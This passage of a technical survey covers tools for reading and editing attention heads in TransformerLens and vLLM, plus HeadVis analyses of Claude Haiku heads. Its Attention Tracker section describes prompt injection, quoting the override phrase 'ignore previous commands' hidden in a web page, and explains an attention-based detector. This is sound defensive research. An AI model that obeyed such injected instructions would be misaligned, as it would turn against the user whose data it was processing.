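Some adapters avoid the risk by leaving attention entirely to the native code. The adapter for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images as well as text, does this because the library's general version of attention would be correct for text but wrong for images. This probably leaves fewer points to hook between the inputs and outputs of that code.

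### Models that load and models that someone has checked

Larson says the bridge covered 48 architectures and 9,000 models at launch, compared with about two dozen families when version 2.0 came out. The library's current README lists more than 50 families. These totals include any model whose architecture has an adapter, whether or not anyone has run that model and compared it with the original. Most of the 9,000 are fine-tuned or resized versions of a few base models.

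The library separately records which models have been verified. A verification suite compares the bridge's outputs with those of the underlying Hugging Face model. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* lists the results in a table, with a status, a verification date and a score for the quality of the model's text, tested only in English. In code, `TransformerBridge.list_supported_models(verified_only=True)` lists the verified models, and `check_model_support` reports separately whether a model is supported and whether anyone has verified it.

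Even "verified" can mean that only a much smaller model was tested. In the summer of 2026, contributors added more than 30 adapters in one change, with Anthropic's Claude listed as co-author. They tested the MiniMax-M2 adapter on a tiny model with the same layout and random weights. Its logits matched Hugging Face's exactly, but the notes list the real models, with over 100 billion weights each, as still needing a test on larger hardware. A tiny model can show that the adapter maps the modules correctly, but it is a poor test of how 16-bit rounding errors build up over dozens of layers.

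The registry listed 11 MPT models as verified, but every checkpoint that used Hugging Face's newer spelling of the class name failed to load. The existing test missed this because it built its model directly in code, skipping the name lookup that users depend on.

The verification suite assumes a transformer's structure, so it doesn't cover Mamba models, which use no attention. Mamba models have 81 tests of their own, and TransformerLens' README describes their forward pass as bit-for-bit identical to Hugging Face's.

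### Raw weights or compatibility mode

HookedTransformer folded and centred the weights by default. The bridge leaves them alone unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which applies the same processing and sets up the old hook names. With `no_processing=True`, it sets up the names and leaves the weights as they are. That makes three ways to use the same GPT-2:

| | Default | Old names only | Full compatibility mode |
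|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Original | Original | Folded and centred |
| Head outputs, ten tokens | 1 × 10 × 768, heads joined | 1 × 10 × 12 × 64 | 1 × 10 × 12 × 64 |
| Logits match Hugging Face's | Yes | Yes | No, because of the centring |
| Suited to | Comparisons with the original, text generation | Old head-editing code, tests of a new adapter | Direct logit attribution, logit lens, sizes of residual vectors |

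The logit lens applies the final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream of an earlier layer to show what the model would predict from that layer. Like direct logit attribution, it needs processed weights, because existing code relies on the output matrix already including the normalisation gain.

Many head experiments don't depend on the choice of mode. Attention patterns are the same in both modes apart from rounding. Patching a head's output from one prompt into another also has the same effect in either mode, provided that both runs use the same one. In the raw model, the saved output and the output it replaces both contain the head's value bias, so the patch doesn't change the bias. In the processed model, neither output contains it, because the layer adds it separately.

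If a researcher saves head outputs from the raw model, switches to compatibility mode and patches them in, the model counts the value bias twice. The switch changes the weights in place, and only reloading the model undoes it. TransformerLens' page on compatibility mode also warns against enabling the mode twice, which is easy to do by rerunning a notebook cell. A researcher who needs both modes can load two copies of the model under different names if there is enough memory.

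Processing the weights is riskier in mixture-of-experts models, which have several alternative MLPs ("experts") per layer and send each token to the few with the highest scores. Folding introduces only rounding errors, but if two experts have almost equal scores, such an error can change which one the model uses, and the two may produce quite different outputs. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 for Mixtral at half precision. It recommends unprocessed weights or higher precision for mixture-of-experts models.

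The code below silences head 3 of layer 5 at position 6 with the original weights:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)

def silence(z, hook):            # z: [1, 10, 12, 64]
    z[:, 6, 3, :] = 0
    return z

tokens = bridge.to_tokens(text, prepend_bos=False)
logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    tokens,
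    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", silence)],
)
```

Because it uses the original weights, this edit has the same effect as the NNsight version.

### Old names that lead to other tensors

The documentation is inconsistent about when the old names work. According to the page on compatibility mode, they exist only after the user turns that mode on, but the TransformerLens migration guide shows `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` as an alternative to `blocks.0.hook_in` on any bridge. A missing name normally causes an error, except when hooks are chosen by a filter, a function that picks hook points by name. If a filter looks for names ending in "hook_z" and finds none, no hook is attached, the run finishes normally, and the edit appears to have no effect.

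Some old names may also now refer to a different kind of tensor. In HookedTransformer, `hook_result` held each head's contribution as a vector of 768 numbers. TransformerLens' page on the bridge's structure maps this name to the attention layer's main output, with shape [text, position, width] and no head axis. If that is right, the old expression `result[0, 6, 3]` now gives a single number, entry 3 of the whole layer's output at position 6, instead of head 3's contribution there. To get the separate contributions, the user has to call `set_use_attn_result(True)`, which uses as much extra memory as it did before.

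The same page lists attention patterns as [head, position, position], without the axis for texts that the scores have. `pattern[:, 3]` selects head 3 if that axis is present, and position 3 in every head if it is not. Position 6 can also be a different token in a normal run than in text generation, because a normal run on a string puts a start token first by default, while generation ignores the default setting and follows the tokenizer's own convention.

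Printing the shape inside the hook reveals most of these mistakes, but not all, because the start token changes a length that the user may not have counted. Passing token IDs instead of a string avoids that problem because both calls then receive the same input.

### Fused queries, keys and values

The address "layer 5, head 3" assumes that every layer has attention, that every head has its own query, key and value, and that the layer adds the head contributions directly to the residual stream. GPT-2 meets all these conditions, but many newer models don't.

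Fused weights, which produce queries, keys and values in one multiplication, are the easiest complication to deal with. GPT-2 puts all the queries first, then the keys, then the values, but other families use another order. BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, stores the three vectors head by head. With GPT-2's sizes, each head would then take up 192 consecutive entries:

| Head 3 | All queries first | Head by head |
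|---|---|---|
| Query | 192–255 | 576–639 |
| Key | 960–1,023 | 640–703 |
| Value | 1,728–1,791 | 704–767 |

Code written for GPT-2 would run without an error on the second layout but read the wrong values, because entries 192 to 255 there hold the query of head 1. The bridge handles this difference in the adapter. For GPT-2 it provides `blocks.5.attn.qkv.q_hook_out` and matching hooks for keys and values, each with a separate head axis. Support isn't yet complete for every family. The notes on MPT, which also fuses queries, keys and values, mention a long-standing failure in one of the hook tests.

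### Heads that share keys and values

While a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Grouped-query attention reduces this memory by letting several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads in each layer but only 8 key-value heads, all with a width of 128:

- The queries contain 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers per position.
- The keys contain 8 × 128 = 1,024, and so do the values.
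- The head outputs again contain 32 × 128 = 4,096, because each query head has its own attention pattern.

Four query heads share each key-value head. Counting from 0, query head h uses key-value head

$$g(h) = \left\lfloor \frac{h}{4} \right\rfloor$$

so head 13 uses key-value head 3, along with heads 12, 14 and 15. Its own output is at entries 1,664 to 1,791 of the joined vector, and silencing it there affects no other head in the layer.

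Editing the values is different because their head axis has only 8 entries, so `v[:, :, 13, :] = 0` fails. `v[:, :, 3, :] = 0` runs, but it silences heads 12, 13, 14 and 15, not head 3, which uses key-value head 0. A script that silences heads through their values, as the TransformerLens demo notebook does, would give wrong results for heads 0 to 7 of this model and stop with an error for the other 24.

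To change the key or value of head 13 alone, a researcher first has to give each query head its own copy of the shared vectors. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.6.0 added a setting for this, `ungroup_grouped_query_attention`. The copies use four times as much memory as the shared vectors. They also allow edits that no change to the trained weights could produce, because in the original model changing one head's value changes it for all four heads that share it.

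These tools can use the wrong head count. While adding an adapter for the vision-language model GLM-4V, contributors found that the bridge's default code reshaped key and value biases using the number of query heads, which broke weight processing. They found the error using a tiny test model with a single key-value head.

### Compressed keys and values

DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models go further. They compress the input at each position j into one short vector c_j, which all heads share, and each head then expands it into its own key and value:

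$$c_j = x_j W_{\mathrm{down}}, \qquad k_j^h = c_j W_{K}^h, \qquad v_j^h = c_j W_{V}^h$$

A separate part of the key encodes position and is shared by all heads. Editing c_j changes the keys and values of every head. Editing one head's key requires access to the expanded vectors, which some fast implementations never compute because they multiply W_K^h into the query instead.

For ordinary models, TransformerLens can give the queries, keys and values separate copies of the residual stream, so a researcher can change the input to a head's query without changing its key or value. The bridge doesn't offer these separate inputs for DeepSeek's models, because the compressed vector feeds both keys and values. This limits path patching. Each head still has its own output before the output projection, so researchers can still silence or replace a whole head as usual.

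### Normalisation after attention

OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises the output of the attention layer instead of its input. The sum over heads is then inside the normalisation:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Norm}\!\left(\sum_{h} z^h W_O^h\right)$$

In GPT-2, removing one head doesn't change the other contributions in that layer. Here it does, because Norm divides the sum of the contributions by its root mean square. Suppose a layer has two heads, with contributions (3, 0) and (0, 4). The root mean square of their sum is about 3.54, so the layer adds (0.85, 1.13) to the residual stream. Without the second head, the root mean square falls to 2.12 and the layer adds (1.41, 0). Removing the second head therefore increases the first head's contribution by two-thirds.

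Ablating a head in such a model therefore measures the combined effect of losing that head and rescaling the others. A researcher can separate the two effects by keeping the divisor from the unedited run. Direct logit attribution also has to use that divisor and the gain applied after it.

The old hook names also refer to something different in these models. In most models, `hook_attn_in` is the residual stream before normalisation. In OLMo 2, according to the page on compatibility mode, it is the residual stream after attention, because OLMo 2 normalises at a different point in the block. The usual weight processing doesn't fit either, so for EXAONE 4.0, which places normalisation the same way, the adapter turns off the folding of normalisation gains and the centring of W_O.

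### Layers without heads

In hybrid models, only some layers have attention. The others use a mechanism, such as Mamba's, that takes less computation because it updates a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of positions. If attention occurs only in layers 3, 7 and 11, there is no "head 3 of layer 5", and a loop over all layers and heads will fail at layer 0.

An entry's position in the stacked weights doesn't always match its layer number. In GPT-2, entry 5 of the stacked OV circuits belongs to layer 5. For a hybrid model, the bridge stacks only the attention layers and gives a warning, so in this example entry 1 belongs to layer 7. `OV_for_attn_layers()` returns the matrices with their original layer numbers, and `blocks_with("attn")` lists the layers that have attention.

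Larson called the hybrid and Mamba support in version 3.0 rough, proof-of-concept work. For Mamba-2, the library can compute a table of how much each position draws on each earlier one, which researchers can compare with attention patterns. The model does not compute this table when it runs, so editing it would not change the output.

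## Reaching heads inside fast serving engines, 2026

Most of the tools so far run on Hugging Face's Transformers library, whose model code is easy to read but slow at generating text. Companies with many users instead run their models in a serving engine, a program designed to generate as many tokens per second as possible on a set of GPUs. Researchers want the same speed when an experiment needs thousands of generated answers or a very large model. By 2026, several groups had released software for reading and editing activations inside an engine. Most of it gives access to the residual stream, but individual heads are harder to reach.

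All of these tools work with vLLM. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) describes vLLM as the most widely used open-source engine and counts more than 1,000 supported model architectures. Its developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day, so a tool that depends on vLLM's internal code needs constant upkeep.

vLLM has its own code for each model, and names and contents can differ from those in Transformers. For Llama, it merges the three query, key and value matrices into one. Its Llama layers also return two tensors, the MLP's output and the residual stream without that output, and leave the addition to a combined operation at the start of the next layer. A hook that takes the first tensor for the residual stream gets only what one MLP added.

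### Batches, stored keys and recorded operations

After each forward pass, an engine removes finished requests and adds new ones, without waiting for the whole batch to finish. To avoid padding short texts, vLLM lays all the tokens of a pass end to end in one array, with no separate axis for texts.

A serving engine can process tokens from several requests in one pass, so a tool that edits one request must locate that request's rows. Suppose a pass processes a new ten-token prompt, one new token for a request that already has 57, and a new five-token prompt. In a model of width 4,096, the residual stream then has shape 16 × 4,096, and the requests start at rows 0, 10 and 11. Row 6 is position 6 of the first text, row 10 is position 57 of the second, and row 13 is position 2 of the third. The same rows may belong to other requests in the next pass. *vLLM-lens* (Cooney, 2026) describes a plug-in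 that looks up these boundaries at every pass, so that an edit reaches only the request that specified it.

The KV cache holds the keys and values of earlier tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128 and two bytes per number, it takes up

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes per token}$$

or about 1.1 GB for a text of 8,192 tokens. vLLM splits the cache into small blocks that can lie anywhere in GPU memory, so one head's keys no longer form a single array.

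If two prompts begin with the same text, vLLM can reuse the stored keys and values for that part. It then skips the computation at those positions, so a hook never receives their activations. Changing the residual stream in layer 5 also changes the keys and values in later layers, and vLLM could reuse these for an unedited request with the same opening. A tool has to prevent this, or the baseline may contain part of the edit.

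Finally, vLLM records the GPU operations of a pass once and replays the recording, called a CUDA graph. This saves the time Python needs to start each operation. But a replay doesn't run any Python code, so it skips ordinary PyTorch hooks. Users can turn the recordings off, which vLLM calls eager mode, but this slows generation. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, avoid the need for eager mode by building their plug-in's copying and steering operations into the recording.

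### Why a fused kernel leaves no attention pattern

A fused attention kernel, as mentioned earlier, returns the head outputs without storing the pattern. It goes through the keys and values in blocks and keeps only three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far m, a sum ℓ, and a weighted sum of value vectors o. For a new block with scores s_j and values v_j, let m′ be the largest score including that block. The kernel updates

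$$\ell \leftarrow e^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad o \leftarrow e^{m-m'}\,o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}\,v_j$$

and, after the last block, returns the head output z = o/ℓ.

Take the scores 2, 0 and 1 from the earlier example, with the first two in one block and the third in another:

1. After the first block, m = 2, ℓ = 1 + 0.135 = 1.135 and o = v₁ + 0.135v₂.
2. The second block adds 0.368 to ℓ, which becomes 1.503, and 0.368v₃ to o.
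3. Dividing o by ℓ gives 0.67v₁ + 0.09v₂ + 0.24v₃, the same result as before.

If the text had ended after the first block, the weight on the first token would have been 0.88. The third score lowers it to 0.67, but by then the kernel has discarded the first two scores. The full attention pattern never exists, so a hook can't copy or change it. The queries, keys and values that go into the kernel are still available, and so are the head outputs.

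The slower attention that nnterp relies on, which does create the pattern, is called "eager" attention in Transformers. vLLM's similarly named eager mode brings back Python hooks but still uses fused attention.

The main cost of eager attention is memory, because the pattern has an entry for every pair of positions. For Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt of 8,192 tokens and 16-bit numbers, the sizes are

| Saved activations | One layer | All 32 layers |
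|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 67 MB | 2.1 GB |
| Head outputs | 67 MB | 2.1 GB |
| Keys and values | 34 MB | 1.1 GB |
| Attention patterns of all heads | 4.3 GB | 137 GB |

The attention patterns take up more than eight times as much memory as the model's weights. A researcher who needs only one layer's patterns can discard the rest as the model runs, but even those grow to 69 GB at 32,768 tokens, most of the memory of an 80 GB GPU.

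Often one row of the attention pattern is enough, such as the row showing where the last token attends. A tool can save that token's query and all the keys, then compute the row afterwards with the model's own scaling. For one head and 8,192 tokens, the row has 8,192 weights, compared with 67 million in the full pattern.

Editing the pattern takes more work, since the change has to reach the head output that the kernel has already computed. Some edits have a shortcut. To stop position i from attending to position j and rescale the other weights to sum to one, a tool needs only the weight A_ij and the value vector v_j:

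$$\tilde z_i = \frac{z_i - A_{ij}\,v_j}{1 - A_{ij}}$$

In the example, removing the first token leaves weights of 0.27 and 0.73 on the other two. The shortcut is inaccurate when A_ij is close to 1, because it divides by 1 − A_ij, which is then tiny, and this magnifies rounding errors. For heads that put nearly all their attention on the first token, the tool therefore has to recompute attention without the blocked position.

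### Where a head is when several GPUs share a layer

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so tensor parallelism gives each GPU part of every layer. vLLM Academy's *Chapter 7* describes the usual arrangement, in which each GPU takes some columns of the query, key and value matrices and the matching rows of the output matrix. In practice, each GPU holds a group of whole heads. Because an attention layer's output is a sum over heads, each GPU can add up its own heads' contributions, and an all-reduce operation then adds these partial sums and gives every GPU the total.

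On four GPUs, each one holds 8 of the 32 query heads in a Llama-3.1-8B layer and 2 of the 8 key-value heads. With H heads and G GPUs, both counted from 0, head h is at

$$\mathrm{GPU} = \left\lfloor \frac{h}{H/G} \right\rfloor, \qquad \text{local index} = h \bmod \frac{H}{G}$$

Head 13 is therefore local head 5 on GPU 1. Its output fills entries 640 to 767 of a 1,024-entry vector there, whereas it would fill entries 1,664 to 1,791 of a 4,096-entry vector if the whole model ran on one GPU.

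Using the wrong offset may not cause an error. PyTorch treats the slice 1664:1792 of a 1,024-entry vector as empty, so setting it to zero changes nothing and the head appears not to matter. Applying the local slice 640:768 on every GPU silences heads 5, 13, 21 and 29.

The residual stream is easier to handle, because all four GPUs hold identical copies after the all-reduce. vLLM-Lens reads it from one GPU and applies steering to all of them. If a hook instead adds a steering vector on each GPU before the all-reduce, the model receives four times the intended vector. *Distributed Execution, Parallelism & KV Cache Transfer*, a guide to vLLM's code, explains that only the first GPU adds the output bias, to avoid the same multiplication. The partial sum on that GPU therefore contains a constant that the others lack.

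Engines can also put different layers on different GPUs (pipeline parallelism), so a head's layer number helps determine which GPU holds it. In announcements from October and November 2026, vLLM (2026) lists sparse attention and context parallelism for the newer models Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. With context parallelism, the keys that one head needs may be spread over several GPUs. With sparse attention, the model attends to only some earlier positions, so a full row of attention weights recomputed from all the keys would include weights that the model never used.

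### What each tool can reach

vLLM has had a built-in way to save residual streams since version 0.18. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that its purpose is to supply training data for small "draft" models, which guess several tokens ahead for the large model to check. vLLM passes the residual streams of chosen layers to a dummy draft model, which does no computation and only stores them in its own KV cache. It saves prompt tokens only and has no function for editing. Four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 MB for an 8k-token prompt. The attention patterns of four layers with 32 heads each would take up 64 times as much.

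vLLM-Lens, which the UK government published in April 2026, can both read the residual stream and add vectors to it at chosen layers and positions. Different requests in the same batch can have different edits. It has no functions for single heads, and Cooney says that users who need other hooks have to edit its source code. He recommends NNsight or TransformerLens to anyone who wants more flexibility.

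NNsight's vLLM version keeps the tracing blocks described earlier and, according to NDIF's release notes, requires vLLM 0.12 or later. One documented example replaces an MLP's output. The same mechanism gives access to module inputs, so it should also reach head outputs at the input of the output projection, with the offsets adjusted if the heads are split across several GPUs. To get the attention pattern, a user has to read the queries and keys and compute the weights from them.

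vLLM Hook, from IBM, comes closest to ready-made head access. Its users list heads as pairs of layer and head number in a configuration file. Version 1, from November 2026, supplies three "workers": one saves residual streams, one saves queries and keys, and one steers the residual stream. An analysis function then recomputes attention for the listed heads. To edit a head output, a user has to write a new worker. If that worker uses ordinary hooks, it runs only in eager mode.

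In *vLLM.hook*, a presentation of the earlier version, Ko and Chen (2026) claimed a "programmability" of 100% for the plug-in and 12.23% for vLLM's own extraction, based on more than 600 conference papers. The 100% presumably includes workers that users could write themselves. The presentation also lists Spotlight, a contributed method for steering attention, but the use cases in the version 1 paper don't include it.

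In August 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, released the library it runs on. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, says the library can read and write at 34 places, which have the same names for every architecture. These include the residual stream after a layer and a place called "attn". The announcement doesn't specify whether any of them separates single heads or gives access to the attention pattern.

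DMI, from the University of Maryland, can only read activations so far, though steering is planned. *DMI* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists attention patterns, residual streams and parts of the KV cache among the activations the tool saves. It currently supports only the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families.

| Tool | Residual stream | Single head output | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
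| vLLM's own extraction | Read, prompt only | No | No |
| vLLM-Lens 1.1.0 | Read and edit | No | No |
| NNsight on vLLM | Read and edit | Probably both, with manual offsets | User has to recompute it |
| vLLM Hook, version 1 | Read and edit | Only with a custom worker | Read, by recomputing it |
| interp-engine | Read and edit | Not specified | Not specified |
| DMI | Read | Only with an added hook point | Read |

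### How much faster

Every speed figure below comes from the developers of the tool in question.

| Tool | Model and task | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | OPT-30B, 1,000 completions, saving one layer's residual stream at every token | One GPU on the Isambard cluster | 8.1 times as fast as Transformers, 10.6 times NNsight 0.6.3 on vLLM, 44.8 times TransformerLens |
| vLLM Hook | Phi-3-mini, steering the residual stream | Not given | 2.7 seconds, against 25.1 in Transformers |
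| interp-engine | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general throughput | Not given | More than 40 times Transformers |
| interp-engine | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Neuronpedia's Jacobian Lens | Not given | About 7 times as fast as Transformers |

The vLLM-Lens developers had tuned their plug-in on the same cluster, which they acknowledge may bias the comparison. The plug-in was still about 20% slower than vLLM without any reading of activations. They expected an unreleased version of NNsight to catch up with vLLM-Lens. In a provisional test, that version matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. NNsight has had several releases since, and their speed may differ.

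vLLM-Lens also runs on several machines at once. Its developers applied three lie-detection probes to 371 conversations with Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters. This took 4 minutes 26 seconds on four machines with four H100 GPUs each. They couldn't get a comparable time for NNsight because it ran out of memory.

Yu and colleagues compared DMI with vLLM's own extraction while Qwen3-4B processed prompts in batches of 16 to 32. DMI saved about 13 times as much data per token and added 1/17 to 1/15 as much delay. They found that vLLM Hook reached its limit at much lower request rates than DMI, but their comparison predates version 1 of vLLM Hook, which keeps the CUDA graphs.

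Most of the gain over Transformers comes from vLLM itself. The tests suit vLLM well because many of their tasks generate text for many requests, where batching and the KV cache help most. The gain is probably smaller for activation-patching experiments, which usually need one forward pass per edit and no generated text. None of the tests measured edits to single heads.

A faster engine can also reproduce a model's activations less exactly. Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between activations in Transformers and vLLM can cause bugs when a researcher trains on one and deploys on the other. Even within vLLM, the other requests in a batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. vLLM can be made to match a model's training code bit for bit, but this reduced throughput by 9% in vLLM's own test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When a head's effect is small, it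 helps to first measure how much the logits vary across several runs of the unedited model.

Lin reports comparing interp-engine's outputs with those of Transformers and other tools on more than 50 models, and finding errors in the other tools in the process. IBM's *vLLM.hook* describes its saved residual streams as numerically equivalent to those from vLLM's own extraction. This does not show that they match those from Transformers, where researchers usually choose the heads.

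### Attention Tracker

Attention Tracker detects prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model is supposed to treat as data. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains "ignore previous commands" followed by a new task. The method relies on certain heads that attend less to the original instruction when the text contains such an attack.

vLLM Hook's version looks at how these heads distribute their attention at the last token of the prompt. It computes a "focus score", the share that goes to the instruction out of all the attention on the instruction and the user's text. Suppose each chosen head puts 0.30 of its attention on the instruction, 0.10 on the user's text and the rest on other tokens, such as the first. The score is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If an attack reverses the first two figures, the score falls to 0.25. A low score marks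 the prompt as suspicious.

The example configuration for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B lists 41 of the model's 1,280 heads, in 13 of its 40 layers:

```json
"important_heads": [[6, 9], [7, 20], [8, 1], ...],
"hookq_mode": "last_token"
```

The second line makes the plug-in save only the last token's query. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the full patterns of these 41 heads would take up 5.5 GB at 16 bits, while the rows for the last token take up less than 1 MB. To compute those rows, the plug-in also needs the keys, which take up about 218 MB if it saves all of them in those 13 layers. Attention Tracker therefore doesn't need eager attention, but it still has to move much more data than the final score contains.

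Ko and Chen measured 1.060 seconds on Granite 3.1 8B without detection and 1.072 seconds with it, an increase of 1%. Asking the same model in a separate call whether the prompt was an attack brought the total to 1.153 seconds, 9% more than without detection. They don't specify the GPU or the length of the prompts, and longer prompts would require saving more keys. In the published design, the analysis runs after the model has finished, so a service that blocks attacks has to hold back the answer until the score is ready.

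A residual-stream tool such as vLLM-Lens can't compute this score, because the residual stream doesn't record which positions a head attended to. It could run a different detector, such as a probe trained on the residual stream. Ko and colleagues include such a probe for attacks that arrive through an AI agent's tools.

The earlier objections to attention maps as explanations matter less here, since a detector only has to predict attacks, not show what caused an answer. But the list of heads applies to only one model. Ko and colleagues did not build the search for those heads into vLLM Hook, so users have to find them with slower tools first and repeat the search when the model changes.

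## Reading a head's behaviour over a whole dataset, 2026

Attention Tracker relies on heads chosen for their behaviour on one kind of prompt, and the name movers in GPT-2 small were labelled for their behaviour on another. Most text resembles neither kind of prompt, and the same heads may do other things on it.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found two unrelated functions in head 10.2 of GPT-2 small. The head copies digits, so that "Image 2/8" earlier in a text makes "8" more likely after "Image 5/". It also helps predict the random-looking characters at the end of some web links. When they ablated each head in layer 10 in turn, removing 10.2 had the largest effect on the loss in both tasks. Someone who had studied only one task would have correctly described what the head does there, but a label based on that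 result would have been misleading.

Anthropic built HeadVis, an interactive viewer, to show what a head does across a large sample of ordinary text. In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues used it on heads from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool's most detailed views break activations down into features.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for something a person can describe, such as "this token is a first name". A feature's activation measures how strongly it is present at a given position. Models seem to use many more features than their vectors have dimensions, but only a few at a time.

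A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find these directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations f_m, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$x = \sum_m f_m\, d_m + b + \varepsilon$$

Here d_m is the direction of feature m, b is a constant, and ε is the part the SAE does not reconstruct. Training penalises large errors and too much feature activity. The features come unlabelled, so people or language models label each one by reading the texts on which it is most active.

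Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE on the joined head outputs of each layer in GPT-2 small. In most layers, about 15 to 20 features were active at a time. Replacing the real vectors with the SAE's reconstructions usually kept over 80% of the benefit of the layer's attention, compared with zeroing it. The researchers inspected 30 features per layer and could make sense of about 80% of them. Any explanation in terms of these features therefore leaves out what the SAE fails to reconstruct and relies on some doubtful labels.

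### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

A head's score for two positions depends on the residual vectors at both, combined through its QK circuit. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replaced each vector with its sum of features and multiplied out the product. In the earlier notation, and with the normalisation step treated as a fixed scaling, this gives

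$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}} \sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\, f_n(j)\,\big(d_m W_{QK}\, d_n^{\top}\big) + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Each term in the sum comes from a pair of features, one at the query position i and one at the key position j. If their activations are 3 and 2, and the head's weights give the pair a strength of 0.5 after scaling, the pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. With 50 active features at each position there are 2,500 pairs, so researchers list the largest contributions first.

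Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a "Mary" feature on the query side pairs with a "token after 'Mary'" feature on the key side. A feature for names of aunts and uncles also pairs with itself. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little, so these heads apply at least two separate criteria. The constant b on the query side also pairs with name features, which makes the heads tend to attend to names in general.

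To test this on a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues scaled down the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", but only inside the QK circuits of the most important heads, so the information those heads could copy stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. This required editing about 3–10% of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the other heads, editing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

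QK attribution explains an attention score but not the attention weight that softmax computes from it. A position that scores 5 gets nearly all the attention if the few other positions score 0, but less than 1% if one of them scores 10. Explaining why a head attends to one token may therefore also require explaining why the others scored lower. In models that rotate queries and keys, the score also depends on positional information that the residual stream doesn't contain.

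OV attribution analyses the other half of the head by pairing features at the attended token with features that the head writes at the query position.

### From a score to an explanation

BertViz displayed one text at a time. HeadVis starts from scores that summarise each head over a dataset and plots all heads by any two of these scores. One is an induction score like the one in the TransformerLens notebook, but measured on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. The user picks a head with an extreme score, reads texts on which it attends strongly, and then runs attributions on single pairs of tokens.

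One induction head in Haiku matches rhymes. In a poem, the second token of "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. The strongest QK pair matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. The induction score misses this kind of match because it counts only identical tokens.

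HeadVis also uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. HeadVis plots the queries, the keys and what the head copies for the token pairs where the head writes the largest vectors. Separate clusters suggest separate behaviours. Luger and colleagues treat these plots as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation may not affect the attention score, and two behaviours may differ only along a direction the plot leaves out.

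### A head with three unrelated behaviours

Earlier work at Anthropic had linked an early-layer head in Haiku to measuring the width of a line of text. In HeadVis, the same head turned out to do three things:

- It attends from a line break to the previous one, which helps to compute the line's width.
- It attends between the two tokens of a year, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776.
- It attends between the parts of a long word, such as from "ability" to "interpret".

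Luger and colleagues sorted token pairs into these groups with simple rules, without using the PCA. The groups formed separate clusters in all three plots, and all but a few of the other examples they read fit one of the three groups.

This is good evidence that the head has several functions, but a correct label can still be too broad. When applied to years, QK attribution paired a feature for the token "1" with one for the three digits after it, which suggests a rule for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only to years up to 1986. As a stricter test of the three functions, they propose building three heads that each perform one of them and checking that together they reproduce the original, but they haven't done this yet.

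### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues studied a group of heads that help Haiku answer multiple-choice questions. If the question is when World War II ended, the model has to attend to the option containing 1945. The heads' queries carry a feature indicating that the model is about to answer, and their keys carry a "correct answer" feature. To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature at the right option and added it to a wrong one.

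One of these heads looks different on ordinary text. None of the texts on which it attended most strongly contained a multiple-choice question, and its PCA plots showed one continuous cloud. Attributions on other texts followed a common pattern. In a sentiment-classification example and a two-speaker dialogue, the head again matched content the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to use such content, and the OV circuit always copied the matched content.

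The features differ each time, so the head could have one broad function or many narrow ones that look alike. Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that were close to it after the same multiplication. The closest ones also marked relevant content of some kind. The head therefore treats these features as similar, although they were nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream. The same test on the years feature of the line-width head found only other features about years.

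Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one function. But they examined only a handful of examples, and the description "finds relevant content" is too vague to test. With a precise description, a person or a grader model could go through the dataset and count the cases that don't fit.

### Same-set suppression

The third head attends mostly between names of places, people and teams, but it does not follow the obvious relation between them, such as linking players to their teams. It attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team for which the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known. Luger and colleagues then wrote their own sentences, in which the head attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than to "Modrić", who played there.

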